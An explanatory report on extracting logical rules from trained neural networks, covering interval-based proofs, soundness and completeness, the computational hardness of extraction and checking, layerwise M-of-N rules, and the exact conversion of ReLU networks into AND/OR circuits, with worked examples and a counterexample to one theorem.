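The network's output is 1.5 − h₁ − h₂, and the label is True when the output is at least 0. The rule to test is "IF x₁ and x₂ are both between 0 and 1 THEN True".

1. Work forwards from the inputs. The difference between x₁ and x₂ is at most 1 in either direction, so h₁ and h₂ both lie between 0 and 1. The output then lies between −0.5 and 1.5. This interval includes negative numbers, so the rule is not yet proven.

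2. Assume that the rule is wrong. Some input that meets its conditions must then give an output below 0, which requires h₁ + h₂ to be more than 1.5.

3. Work backwards to the hidden units. Since h₂ is at most 1, h₁ must be more than 0.5. For the same reason, h₂ must be more than 0.5.

4. Work backwards to the inputs. Now x₁ must exceed x₂ by more than 0.5, and x₂ must exceed x₁ by more than 0.5. This is impossible, so the rule is correct.

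Craven explains that an earlier interval test by Gallant only worked forwards, so it would have stopped after the first step. It could prove some rules but missed many that backward reasoning can prove.

In a larger network, the method uses linear programming, a standard technique for finding the highest or lowest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. The sigmoid units in Thrun's networks are not linear, but a sigmoid's output always rises with its input z, so an interval for the output corresponds to an interval for z. Because z is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, its interval gives linear constraints on that layer. The method goes through the layers repeatedly in both directions, and each pass either narrows the intervals or leaves them unchanged.

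### Correct rules that the method can't prove

If the analysis ends without a contradiction, the rule may still be correct, because the method considers each layer separately and can miss how the hidden units depend on each other.

Suppose a network has three hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁)

h₂ = max(0, x₂)

h₃ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

The network's output is 0.5 − h₁ − h₂ + h₃. If both inputs are between 0 and 1, h₃ equals h₁ + h₂, so the output is always 0.5. The rule "IF x₁ and x₂ are both between 0 and 1 THEN True" is therefore correct.

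The forward step finds that h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, and h₃ between 0 and 2. Assuming that the output is negative changes only the upper limit of h₃, which falls to 1.5. After that, neither layer narrows the intervals further. The intervals still allow all three hidden units to be 1, which would give an output of −0.5. No input can produce these values, because h₃ is 2 when h₁ and h₂ are both 1, but the separate intervals don't record this connection.

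Narrower rules are easier to prove. Splitting each input range into quarters gives 16 smaller squares, and the forward step alone proves the rule for each. In the square where both inputs are between 0 and 0.25, for example, h₁ and h₂ are at most 0.25 and h₃ is at least 0, so the output can't be negative. Together, the 16 rules prove the original claim, though a single rule would be enough to state it.

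Thrun suggested that a nonlinear method considering several layers at once could prove more general rules, but warned that efficient versions might also accept incorrect ones. When a proof fails, running the network on sampled inputs may still refute the rule, since one counterexample is enough. If sampling finds no counterexample, the rule remains undecided.

### Safe positions for a robot arm

Thrun tried the method on a network that predicted the position of a five-jointed robot arm's tip from the angles of its joints. The network had five hidden units, and he trained it on 8,192 examples. The arm stood on a table, and some combinations of joint angles would have driven the tip into the table. Thrun wanted rules that separated the safe combinations from the unsafe ones.

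His program started with a random joint setting that no existing rule covered. It gradually widened the allowed range of each angle and checked at each stage whether it could still prove the rule. One starting point had an upper and a lower limit for each of the five angles. The program was able to remove eight of the ten limits, leaving

IF joint 2 ≤ 90.5° AND joint 3 ≤ 27.3° THEN SAFE.

This rule covered 17.1% of all possible settings. But most rules covered far less, and each additional rule added less coverage than the ones before.

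| Rules extracted | Average coverage per rule | Total coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.79% | 30.2% |
| 100 | 2.59% | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 1.20% | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.335% | 84.4% |

(Thrun also writes that 11 rules were enough to cover more than half of the settings, which doesn't fit these figures.)

The rules became narrower near the decision boundary. Each rule covers a flat-sided box, so no finite number of boxes can exactly fill the space on either side of the curved boundary. The difficulty of proving general rules may also have made the boxes smaller.

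A proven rule can still label a dangerous setting SAFE if the network itself misjudges where the tip will be.

Each proof can require a lot of computation because it takes several runs of linear programming. Thrun warned that an unguided search for rules could take a very long time, although in his experiments the analysis converged reasonably fast and he extracted rules from larger networks in a reasonable time. He suggested that a decision-tree program trained on the same examples as the network could propose rules for the interval method to check. He also noted that his method could be combined with the more efficient search from Craven and Shavlik's 1994 work.

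### Soundness and completeness

In logical terms, a set of rules for a class is sound if the network assigns that class to every input that meets at least one of the rules. It is complete if every input that the network assigns to the class meets at least one rule. A set that is both sound and complete has 100% fidelity over all possible inputs, if inputs that meet no rule are counted as outside the class.

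Thrun's robot-arm rules are sound but not complete, since 15.6% of the settings still had no rule after 10,000 rules. The full rule sets from NN2Rules are both sound and complete. Trepan guarantees neither property, although its tree assigns a class to every input. El Mekkaoui and colleagues use "completeness" in a weaker sense, to mean the share of input examples that the rules cover. A rule set can cover all of these examples and still miss other inputs.

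Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (2001), in *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks*, sought formal guarantees without testing every input. Their method places a network's possible inputs in a partial order, in which some pairs of inputs are ordered and others are not, and uses this order to skip parts of the search.

A single query can prove a rule if switching an input on can never change the network's label from True to False. Suppose such a network has ten True/False inputs. If the label is True when only x₁ and x₂ are on, it must also be True for the other 255 combinations in which both are on, which proves the rule "IF x₁ AND x₂ THEN True". Similarly, if the label is False when every input except x₁ is on, it must be False for all 512 combinations in which x₁ is off.

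Garcez and colleagues proved that their method is sound and complete for a class of networks they call regular. For these networks, the method is pedagogical and uses some rules to reduce the number of inputs it has to consider and others to shorten the result.

Other networks aren't regular as a whole, but Garcez and colleagues showed that they always contain smaller networks that are. For these other networks, the method is decompositional. It extracts rules from each part and combines them so that the final set stays sound. The proof of completeness covers only regular networks, so the combined rules may miss some inputs that the network assigns to a class. Such gaps are hard to avoid when working with the parts separately, because a conclusion may depend on how the parts vary together, as it did in the network with three hidden units.

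Garcez and colleagues report that very high fidelity is possible on standard test problems and real-world applications. A fidelity score is easier to interpret for sound rules than for MofN or Trepan, because sound rules and the network can disagree only on inputs that no rule covers.

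## What limits rule extraction?

### Too many rules

A list of correct rules can still be too long to use. Towell and Shavlik warned that Saito and Nakano's search method "may drown researchers in a sea of rules". It produced more than 400 rules for one of 23 outputs, and at that rate the whole network would need over 9,000.

Saito and Nakano had no expert rules from which to name the hidden units, so they wrote rules directly from inputs to outputs. Such rules can't share intermediate steps, which is also why a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) can grow quickly.

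A few hundred rules may be manageable in some settings. Towell and Shavlik pointed out that SUBSET's 300 or so rules were fewer than many handwritten expert systems contain. But the people who write an expert system choose its concepts and know why each rule is there, while nobody has organized an extracted list this way.

Someone who wants to understand a single decision also needs much less than the full list. If the rules describe when the output is True, any one rule that applies explains a True answer, and in Saito and Nakano's case that rule has at most four conditions. A False answer is harder to explain because the reader has to see that none of the 400 rules applies. A separate set of rules for False would help but make the list even longer.

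M-of-N rules shorten many lists of rules without losing anything. Most other ways of shortening them introduce errors, and Towell and Shavlik conceded that nobody can limit the kinds of errors without copying each unit and all its links. The rules may fail to apply when a unit is on, or apply when it is off. Adding conditions can remove these errors, but a program that keeps adding conditions ends up rewriting the network as a set of rules.

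### How hard exact extraction is

According to Zhou, Mostefa Golea's 1996 paper on the computational complexity of rule extraction found that, in many cases, extracting rules from a trained network and extracting them directly from the data are both NP-hard. Zhou doesn't specify the cases. For years, researchers judged extraction methods mainly by experiment. *Truth will come to light* (Tickle, Andrews and colleagues, 1998), which Golea co-authored, called for a consistent theory to replace what had been "a disparate collection of empirical results".

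An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

The standard example is satisfiability, the task of deciding whether any combination of True and False inputs makes a logical formula True. The problem is NP-hard even when the formula is an AND of ORs with three conditions each. With 100 inputs, there are about 10³⁰ combinations.

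A small threshold network can encode any formula of this kind, using one hidden unit for each OR. In each unit, plain conditions get a weight of 1, negated conditions get a weight of −1, and the bias is 0.5 minus the number of negated conditions. The table shows three such units.

| OR to encode | The hidden unit is on when | The only input that turns it off |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ OR x₂ OR x₃ | x₁ + x₂ + x₃ > 0.5 | (0, 0, 0) |
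| x₁ OR NOT x₂ OR NOT x₃ | x₁ − x₂ − x₃ > −1.5 | (0, 1, 1) |
| NOT x₁ OR NOT x₂ OR x₃ | −x₁ − x₂ + x₃ > −1.5 | (1, 1, 0) |

The output unit gives each of the three hidden units a weight of 1 and has a bias of 2.5, so it turns on only when all three are on. This network outputs True for five of the eight possible inputs. If it had five more hidden units, one for each of those five inputs, and an output bias of 7.5, so that all eight hidden units must be on, it would never output True.

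Deciding whether a network that encodes a logical formula ever outputs True is the same problem as deciding whether the formula is satisfiable. Anyone can check all eight combinations of three inputs, but no known method is fast in every case for a network with 100 inputs and several hundred hidden units.

A program that could quickly extract an exact DNF from every threshold network would therefore solve satisfiability. If the DNF came out empty, the formula encoded by the network would have no solution, and otherwise any AND in the DNF would provide one. The DNF may be too long to write down, but extraction can be hard even when the DNF is short. For example, "always False" completely describes a network that never outputs True, but this description can still be hard to find.

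A decompositional method can easily find the layered description of the same network. Each hidden unit has only three links, so a subset search recovers its OR immediately, and the output unit is a plain AND. Together they give back the original formula as an exact circuit. For these networks, the hard part is finding which inputs make the circuit True.

### Checking a rule is hard too

Checking a proposed rule is not necessarily easier. In the network above, the rule "always False" is correct exactly when the formula has no solution. One counterexample refutes the rule, but no known method can quickly confirm in every case that none exists. The hardest problems of this type are called co-NP-complete.

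Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, proved that checking rules against a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. The proof also encodes a formula in a network, but the inputs can be any numbers, so the construction must handle values between 0 and 1. It uses a function that raises negative numbers to 0, lowers numbers above 1 to 1 and leaves the rest unchanged. A few ReLU units can compute this function.

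1. For each input x, the network computes f(2x − 1) to stand for x and f(1 − 2x) to stand for NOT x. An input of 1 gives 1 and 0, an input of 0 gives 0 and 1, and an input of 0.75 gives 0.5 and 0.

2. For each OR, the network adds the values of its three conditions and applies f to the sum.

3. For a formula with q ORs, the network adds their values, subtracts q − 1, and outputs the result or 0, whichever is larger.

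If all inputs are between 0 and 1, the output reaches 1 only when every OR has the value 1. In that case, every OR has at least one condition with a positive value. Rounding each input to 0 or 1 makes that condition True, so the rounded inputs are a solution to the formula. The rule "IF every input is between 0 and 1 THEN the output is below 1" is therefore correct exactly when the formula has no solution.

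Wurm also showed that counterexamples are easy to check once each hidden unit is set to on or off, because the network then reduces to a set of linear inequalities, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. The difficulty is the number of on/off combinations, which can exceed a trillion for 40 hidden units.

The result holds for simple propositional rules, oblique rules and M-of-N rules. M-of-N rules may be easier to read, but they are no easier to check in the worst case. Wurm proved the same result for threshold networks, but that proof puts the formula into the rule's conditions, so it works with any network. The construction in the table puts the formula into the network, which shows that even the simplest rule can be hard to check.

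These results help explain the gaps in the methods that prove their rules. A fast test that could confirm every correct rule would solve satisfiability, so it's not surprising that Thrun's intervals leave some correct rules undecided, or that Garcez and colleagues could prove completeness only for regular networks. (Wurm knew of no earlier attempt to verify extracted rules, but Thrun's method did this in the 1990s.)

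### Worst cases and trained networks

NP-hardness describes the hardest cases of a problem and doesn't determine how hard typical cases are. Researchers don't build their networks from satisfiability formulas, and a trained network may have regularities that make its rules easy to find.

Training is also hard in the worst case. Lin and Vitter proved in *Complexity Results on Learning by Neural Nets* that training is NP-complete even for a type of network with one hidden unit and one output unit, but people routinely train far larger networks. Towell and Shavlik made the same point about their own algorithm, citing both a proof that training some simple classes of networks is NP-complete and Hinton's cubic estimate for training time.

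The comparison with training works best for approximate rules. Training only has to find weights that are good enough, and a decision tree with 95% fidelity may also be good enough. Worst-case hardness is a more serious obstacle for exact methods, because a proof that a rule has no exceptions can't be approximate.

Even exact methods can be fast when a network is sparse. TELL took about a minute on the bird-recognition task because training had left few weights that mattered. That network had a layer designed for extraction, so the result is weak evidence about networks trained without rules in mind.

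### Concepts that no single unit represents

Even when extraction is fast and exact, the units may not correspond to anything a person would name. Suppose a network receives two True/False inputs, fever and rash, and has two hidden ReLU units:

h₁ = max(0, fever + rash)

h₂ = max(0, fever − rash)

| Patient | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither symptom | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fever only | 1 | 1 | 2 |
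| Rash only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both symptoms | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The network distributes the concept of fever over both units. The first counts symptoms, and the second is on only for fever without a rash, so neither represents fever by itself. The next layer can recover fever by adding the two outputs, since the sum exceeds 1.5 exactly when the patient has a fever.

A rule that tests one unit at a time has to take the form "h₁ > 1.5 OR h₂ > 0.5", which looks like two unrelated reasons. Rewriting these conditions in terms of the inputs gives "(fever AND rash) OR (fever AND NOT rash)", which simplifies to "fever". Exact rules are therefore still possible when concepts are distributed, but the intermediate steps are hard to read, and removing them by substitution can multiply the number of rules.

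An oblique condition describes the concept directly as "h₁ + h₂ > 1.5". This works well with two units, but a condition that adds up hundreds of units with different weights is no easier to read than the network. Thrun's method instead avoids the problem by proving rules that relate inputs to outputs without giving any hidden unit a meaning, so its rules don't describe the steps in between.

Units that start with a meaning can also lose it during training. Towell and Shavlik found that the hidden units in their networks usually kept their meanings, but they cited work by Richard Sutton suggesting that this might not hold in general. They suggested that large shifts happen when the expert rules lack a concept that the network needs, and training adapts an existing unit to represent it. A unit called minus10, for example, might come to respond to another part of the DNA as well. Towell and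 Shavlik thought a program should at least flag such units' rules for review.

Early methods also worked poorly when units had outputs far from both 0 and 1, as Alexander and Mozer recognized. Clustering and exact formulas later reduced this problem.

Extracted rules may be hard to understand if the network's inputs mean little on their own. A doctor can interpret a rule about fever, but a rule about individual pixels can be exact and short without describing a handwritten digit in terms a person would use. A rule that requires dark pixels at particular positions may also stop applying if the same digit moves slightly to the left.

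### Layer by layer in image networks

*Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks* (Odense, 2019) tested how readable the different layers of deep networks are. Many of the networks were convolutional, which means they apply the same small pattern detectors at every position in an image.

For each hidden unit, Odense's program chose cut-offs that turned the values in the layer below into True/False conditions, then searched for M-of-N rules that predicted the unit's output. A setting controlled how heavily the search penalized complicated rules. With no penalty, a rule could use any number of conditions, and raising the penalty made the rules shorter but less accurate.

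Odense illustrated this trade-off with a single unit from an image network. One picture showed the unit's weights, and four others showed increasingly simple rules for it. White squares stood for conditions that had to be True, black squares for negated conditions, and gray squares for inputs the rule ignored. This partly addresses the pixel problem, because a reader may recognize an edge or a corner in a picture of a rule, even if the rule would be meaningless as a sentence.

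Odense compared the complexity and error of the rules for every layer in three networks trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two were trained to recognize the digits, one with ReLU hidden units and the other with tanh, a smooth function similar to the sigmoid. The third was an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its own input. Other experiments used different datasets and fully connected networks.

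The architecture, data and training method all affected how complicated the rules were. But in general, M-of-N rules were both simple and accurate only for the final (softmax) layer, which turns the network's last internal values into a probability for each class. NeuroLogic's rules for tweets later showed a similar pattern.

Errors also accumulate when rules for one layer feed into rules for the next. If the rules for each of 100 units are right 99% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all 100 are right at once only about 37% of the time. The next layer can tolerate some of these mistakes, so the final error may be much smaller, but Odense warned that fidelity could drop dramatically.

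Odense argued that neural networks and logical systems don't perform fundamentally different kinds of computation. In most practical cases, a logical system can represent a network to any desired accuracy. The main difference is complexity, and an accurate logical version may be no easier to interpret than the network.

The experiments support this view only for M-of-N rules, and a better search might find better rules of that kind. Some other kind of logical description could still be short and accurate for the inner layers.

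Odense proposed extracting rules only from the final layer and using images to explain the conditions in those rules. In one example, he took three hidden units that, according to the extracted rule, led the network to predict a particular class. He produced an image for each unit with LIME, a method that estimates which parts of an input influenced a result. The rule describes how the network combines the units, and the images suggest what each one responds to. Because the images are only estimates, the combined explanation is less rigorous than the rule alone.

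### Why not learn the rules from the data?

Training a network may seem unnecessary if rules learned directly from the data are as accurate as rules extracted from the network, as C4.5's were on splice junctions. Golea's result doesn't favor either approach, since both can be NP-hard.

Zhou concedes that people who only want an accurate and readable classifier should use another method if it is more accurate than a neural network on their task, since no learning method is best for every problem. For this purpose, extraction is worthwhile only when the network has learned something that direct learning would miss. The accuracy of Craven's Trepan trees showed that this does happen. Alexander and Mozer also suggested that in some domains a symbolic description may generalize more robustly.

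The objection is weaker when people need to understand the network itself. Suppose a bank uses a network to decide which loans to approve, and its auditors train a tree directly on records of past repayments. If the network and the tree are each right 90% of the time, they may still disagree on up to 20% of applicants. The tree may describe very well who repays loans, but the auditors can't use it to explain to a rejected applicant why the network rejected her.

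The auditors could recommend replacing the network with the tree, which may be the best solution if the tree is as accurate. Rules about the network are still useful if the network is more accurate than any readable alternative, if the bank has to explain decisions the network has already made, or if researchers want to know how the network works.

### Choosing between fidelity, accuracy and readability

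Zhou illustrates the conflict between fidelity and accuracy with an earlier extraction method he developed with two colleagues. One configuration produced rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy, and another did the reverse.

The size of the conflict depends on how often the network is wrong. Each of its mistakes costs the rules either fidelity or accuracy, so if e is the share of inputs that the network gets wrong, then

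fidelity + accuracy ≤ 2 − e.

If a network is right 90% of the time, its error rate e is 0.1, and the accuracy and fidelity of the extracted rules can add up to at most 190%. Rules with 98% fidelity can then be at most 92% accurate, and rules that are 95% accurate can have at most 95% fidelity. If the network made no errors, both scores could reach 100%.

Even a network that makes no errors can need too many rules for a person to read. The 21-input majority vote from earlier needs 352,716 ANDs in DNF. Each sound rule for this vote needs at least 11 conditions, so it covers at most 1,024 inputs. If a reader wants no more than ten sound rules, those rules will cover less than 1% of the inputs for which the vote is True. Unsound rules can be shorter and cover more inputs, but they are often wrong. The rule "IF x₁ THEN True", with False as the default, matches the vote on only about 59% of inputs.

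Zhou proposes ignoring either fidelity or accuracy, depending on what the rules are for. This resolves the conflict between those two, but whichever one is kept still conflicts with comprehensibility, because he would judge the rules by that in both cases.

How much fidelity conflicts with readability depends on the rule language. A single M-of-N rule describes the majority vote with perfect fidelity, because it is true when at least M of its N conditions hold. In the inner layers of Odense's image networks, M-of-N rules generally did not resolve the conflict.

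## How does a ReLU network become an exact AND/OR circuit?

Odense describes each layer with M-of-N rules, while Snyder and Vishwanath build a circuit of linear classifiers for the whole network. The circuit gives the same label as the network on every input, and building it requires no rounding, clustering or training examples.

The construction applies to fully connected networks with ReLU hidden units and a single output, N(x). The label is True when N(x) is at least 0. In the formulas below, R(z) means max(0, z).

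### Replacing each ReLU with a choice

A ReLU unit outputs R(z), the maximum of μz where μ can be 0 or 1. If z is 3, the maximum is 3, at μ = 1. If z is −2, the maximum is 0, at μ = 0. The maximizing μ is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off.

A positive outgoing weight preserves the maximum, so 2R(z) is the maximum of 2μz over μ = 0 and μ = 1. A negative weight turns the maximum into a minimum, so −2R(z) is the smaller of 0 and −2z. If z is 3, the options are 0 and −6, and the result is −6. If z is −2, the options are 0 and 4, and the result is 0. Snyder and Vishwanath write τ instead of μ for the choices that belong to a minimum.

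In a network with one hidden layer, every unit has its own choice, so all the maxima combine into one maximum over lists of μ values, and all the minima into one minimum over lists of τ values:

N(x) = max over μ of min over τ of P(μ, τ, x).

P is the network's output formula with each R(z) replaced by μz or τz. For fixed μ and τ, P is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The formula amounts to one convex function minus another. *Representing Piecewise Linear Functions by Functions with Small Arity* (Koutschan, Moser and colleagues, 2023) lists this form among the standard ways to write a piecewise linear function, which is a function made of flat pieces.

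### From max and min to OR and AND

The maximum of a list of numbers is at least 0 exactly when at least one of the numbers is, so testing whether the maximum is at least 0 is the same as applying that test to each number and taking the OR of the results. The minimum is at least 0 exactly when all the numbers are, so testing the minimum gives an AND instead.

Applying this to both parts of the formula gives

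[max over μ of min over τ of P ≥ 0] ⇔ OR over μ of AND over τ of [P ≥ 0].

Both sides are true exactly when there is some μ for which P is at least 0 for every τ. Snyder and Vishwanath remark that there is essentially nothing to prove. The step preserves only the sign of P, which is enough to determine the label.

The refrigerator network from the start of this report is a simple case. Its output is 1 − R(x − 4) − R(4 − x), so both weights are negative and the circuit is a single AND over four choices of τ:

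- Both off: 1 ≥ 0, which is always True
- First on: 1 − (x − 4) ≥ 0, or x ≤ 5
- Second on: 1 − (4 − x) ≥ 0, or x ≥ 3
- Both on: 1 ≥ 0, which is always True

The result is "x ≥ 3 AND x ≤ 5", as before.

### A network with three hidden units

A network with both positive and negative weights needs ORs as well as ANDs. Take three inputs and

N(x) = R(x₁) + R(x₂) − R(x₃) − 1.

The first two units get μ choices and the third gets a τ choice, so P is μ₁x₁ + μ₂x₂ − τ₃x₃ − 1. The four combinations of μ₁ and μ₂ and the two values of τ₃ give eight linear inequalities.

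| μ₁, μ₂ | Inequality for τ₃ = 0 | Inequality for τ₃ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 ≥ 1 | −x₃ ≥ 1 |
| 1, 0 | x₁ ≥ 1 | x₁ − x₃ ≥ 1 |
| 0, 1 | x₂ ≥ 1 | x₂ − x₃ ≥ 1 |
| 1, 1 | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 | x₁ + x₂ − x₃ ≥ 1 |

Each row is an AND, and the circuit is the OR of the rows. The first row is always False because 0 is never at least 1. This leaves six inequalities:

(x₁ ≥ 1 AND x₁ − x₃ ≥ 1)
OR (x₂ ≥ 1 AND x₂ − x₃ ≥ 1)
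OR (x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 AND x₁ + x₂ − x₃ ≥ 1).

At (2, −1, 0.5), the network's output is 2 + 0 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, so the label is True. In the circuit, the first AND holds because 2 and 1.5 are both at least 1. The third AND fails because x₁ + x₂ − x₃ is only 0.5, but the OR is True if any AND is True.

At (0.8, 0.8, 1), the output is 1.6 − 1 − 1 = −0.4, so the label is False. The first two ANDs fail because 0.8 is less than 1. The third AND passes its first test with a value of 1.6 but fails its second with 0.6.

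The first point also shows why the circuit needs more than the third AND. When x₂ is negative, the second unit outputs 0, but x₁ + x₂ still includes the negative value. The first AND covers this case by leaving x₂ out.

### More than one hidden layer

In a deeper network, the z of a later unit itself contains ReLUs. Snyder and Vishwanath handle this with a recursive formula that they call the net operand. For a unit in the first hidden layer, the net operand is just its z, the weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. For any later unit, including the output, it is

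P(μ, τ) = constant + Σ w⁺ · μⱼ · Pⱼ(μ, τ) − Σ w⁻ · τⱼ · Pⱼ(τ, μ).

The sums run over the units j in the previous layer. In the first sum, w⁺ is the weight of a positive link, and in the second, w⁻ is the absolute value of a negative link's weight. Pⱼ is the net operand of unit j.

The last term swaps μ and τ inside Pⱼ because raising the output of a unit with a negative outgoing weight lowers the final output. Every earlier choice that would raise this unit's z therefore belongs to the minimum instead of the maximum. A second negative weight later in the network reverses the swap.

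A small network with two hidden layers and one input shows the effect:

h = R(x)

g₁ = R(h − 1)

g₂ = R(h − 3)

N(x) = g₁ − 2g₂ − 1.

N(x) is −1 up to x = 1, rises to 1 at x = 3, and then falls by 1 per unit of x. The label is therefore True exactly for x from 2 to 4.

Let a be the μ choice for g₁ and b the τ choice for g₂. The unit h affects the output positively through g₁ and negatively through g₂, so it needs both a μ choice, m, and a τ choice, t:

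P = a(mx − 1) − 2b(tx − 3) − 1.

At x = 5, N(x) is −1. If the formula used m in both places, the maximum over m could set h to 0 whenever b is 1, and the term −2(0 − 3) would add 6 to the output. The max-min value would then be 3, and the label would wrongly be True.

With the swap, the label is an OR over a of ANDs over b, each containing an OR over m of ANDs over t. All the branches with a = 0 are False, and removing the constant conditions leaves

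x ≥ 2 AND (x ≤ 2 OR (x ≥ −4 AND x ≤ 4)).

This is equivalent to "x ≥ 2 AND x ≤ 4". The conditions x ≤ 2 and x ≥ −4 appear only because h has two separate choices, which don't have to agree.

Snyder and Vishwanath's pseudocode avoids these extra conditions by working backwards from the output and combining each unit's positive and negative effects before making the μ or τ choice for that unit. When g₁ and g₂ are both on, the output is (h − 1) − 2(h − 3) − 1 = 4 − h. The net weight of h is −1, so h needs only a τ choice, which gives x ≤ 4. When only g₁ is on, the output is h − 2, so h needs only a μ choice, which gives x ≥ 2.

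### Why the same choices work for every unit

The argument so far has a gap when two units in the second layer both receive h. Each unit contains its own R(x), and so its own maximum, but the net operand uses the same m in both. In general this is not allowed, because the maximum of a sum can be smaller than the sum of the maxima. For example, m and 1 − m each have a maximum of 1, so their maxima add up to 2, but m + (1 − m) is always 1.

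It works here because the same choice is best for every unit. Suppose σ is the network's actual state at x, the list of which hidden units are on and which are off. Setting both μ and τ to σ turns every μz or τz back into R(z), so P(σ, σ, x) = N(x). Snyder and Vishwanath prove that for any other choices,

P(μ, σ, x) ≤ N(x) ≤ P(σ, τ, x).

Changing μ alone can't raise the result, and changing τ alone can't lower it. Such a point is called a saddle point, because a saddle curves down in one direction and up in the other.

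At x = 5 in the two-layer network, all three hidden units are on, so σ sets a, m, b and t to 1.

| Choices | P at x = 5 |
|---|---|
| All four equal to 1 | −1 |
| m changed to 0 | −6 |
| a changed to 0 | −5 |
| t changed to 0 | 9 |
| b changed to 0 | 3 |

The proof is by induction on the layers. In the first hidden layer, μ = σ makes each μz as large as possible, whichever units come later. Suppose the inequality holds for every unit in some layer, with τ fixed at σ. Where a unit's outgoing weight is positive, any other μ gives a net operand no larger than the true z. Where the weight is negative, the swap makes the net operand no smaller than the true z, but multiplying by the weight reverses the inequality, so the result is again no larger than its true value. The next layer's net operands therefore can't exceed their true values. The argument for τ is the same with the inequalities reversed.

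### Theorem 1

The saddle point leads to Snyder and Vishwanath's Theorem 1, which holds for any fully connected ReLU network with one output. For d hidden layers,

N(x) = max(μ of layer d) min(τ of layer d) … max(μ of layer 1) min(τ of layer 1) P(μ, τ, x),

and replacing each max with OR and each min with AND gives

[N(x) ≥ 0] ⇔ OR(μ of layer d) AND(τ of layer d) … OR(μ of layer 1) AND(τ of layer 1) [P(μ, τ, x) ≥ 0].

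The order of the operations doesn't matter. Taking all the maxima first can't give more than taking all the minima first, and the alternating order gives a value in between. At a saddle point the two extremes are equal, so all three orders give N(x).

A network of any depth can therefore also be written as a flat OR of ANDs, a disjunctive normal form whose conditions are linear inequalities. For the two-layer network, the only AND that can be True is "x ≥ 2 AND x ≥ −4 AND x ≤ 4".

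A flat form also follows from an older theorem. In *Max-Min Representation of Piecewise Linear Functions*, Ovchinnikov (2000) proved that any piecewise linear function on a closed convex region is a maximum of minimums of its linear pieces. A ReLU network computes such a function. In the two-layer network, the pieces are −1, x − 2 and 4 − x.

Ovchinnikov's proof divides the region into parts within which the pieces never change order. For each part, it takes the minimum of all the pieces that are at least as high as the function there. This minimum equals the function within that part, and the main step is to show that it never exceeds the function in any other part. The maximum of these minimums is therefore the whole function. For example, between x = 1 and x = 3, the function is x − 2 and the only higher piece is 4 − x, so their minimum gives "x ≥ 2 AND x ≤ 4". Every other minimum either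 is the same or includes the piece −1, which makes its AND False, so the whole circuit is again "x ≥ 2 AND x ≤ 4".

This method uses only inequalities that come from the function's real pieces, but it requires finding those pieces first. The net operand comes directly from the weights but uses many more inequalities. With n hidden units in total, there are 2ⁿ choices of μ and 2ⁿ of τ, so Theorem 1 has 4ⁿ inequalities before duplicates are merged. This gives 64 inequalities for three units, about a million for ten and about a trillion for 20. An exact circuit of this size doesn't contradict the hardness results for rule extraction, because writing it out takes exponential time.

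### Keeping only the boundary states

Many of these choices correspond to states that never occur or occur only far from the decision boundary. Snyder and Vishwanath's Theorem 2 is meant to remove them. It keeps the alternating ORs and ANDs but restricts μ and τ to boundary states, the network states that occur on both sides of the decision boundary. A choice for an earlier layer counts only if it forms a boundary state with the choices already made for later layers.

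The network with three hidden units has eight possible states.

| Units that are on | N(x) in this state | Boundary state? |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | No |
| 3 | −x₃ − 1 | No |
| 1 | x₁ − 1 | Yes |
| 1 and 3 | x₁ − x₃ − 1 | Yes |
| 2 | x₂ − 1 | Yes |
| 2 and 3 | x₂ − x₃ − 1 | Yes |
| 1 and 2 | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | Yes |
| 1, 2 and 3 | x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 1 | Yes |

In the first two states the output N(x) is always negative, because x₃ is positive when unit 3 is on. In the other six it can have either sign. Requiring N(x) to be at least 0 in each of these six states gives the six inequalities in the circuit. The two excluded states correspond to the row that was always False.

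Pairing six choices of μ with six of τ gives 36 combinations but only six distinct inequalities, because P depends on just the first two entries of μ and the third entry of τ.

The restricted formula no longer gives the network's numerical output. At (−1, −1, 0), all three units are off and N(x) is −1, but the three remaining rows have minimums of −2, −2 and −3, so the formula gives their maximum, −2. The label is still correct because it depends only on the sign.

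For the two-layer network, the boundary states occur at x = 2 and x = 4. Both have h and g₁ on and differ only in g₂. Restricting the choices to these two states immediately gives "x ≥ 2 AND x ≤ 4".

### Where Theorem 2 fails

Theorem 2 is not true for every network with two hidden layers. The following network is a counterexample:

u₁ = R(x) − 2R(x − 6) − 2

u₂ = R(x − 5) − 2R(x − 11) − 2

N(x) = R(u₁) + R(u₂) − 2.

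R(u₁) is a triangular bump from x = 2 to x = 10 with height 4, and R(u₂) is the same bump moved five units to the right. Their sum is at least 2 from x = 4 to x = 13, so the label is True there and False elsewhere.

The output crosses 0 only at 4 and 13, so there are just two boundary states. At 4, only R(x) is on in the first layer and only R(u₁) in the second. At 13, all four first-layer units are on, but only R(u₂) in the second layer. Theorem 2 then gives these four inequalities:

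| | τ from the state at 4 | τ from the state at 13 |
|---|---|---|
| μ from the state at 4 | x ≥ 4 | x ≤ 8 |
| μ from the state at 13 | x ≥ 9 | x ≤ 13 |

The first row is True from 4 to 8 and the second from 9 to 13. Between 8 and 9 both rows are False, although N(x) is 1 and the correct label is True.

The table shows the error in Snyder and Vishwanath's proof. At x = 8.5, each column contains a True inequality, so for each τ there is a μ that works. An OR of ANDs requires a single μ that works for every τ, but neither row is True in every column. Snyder and Vishwanath find a suitable μ for one τ at a time and then treat it as if it worked for all of them.

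Taking the AND over columns first would give the right answer for this network, "(x ≥ 4 OR x ≥ 9) AND (x ≤ 8 OR x ≤ 13)", but it fails when the signs of all the output weights and the output constant are flipped.

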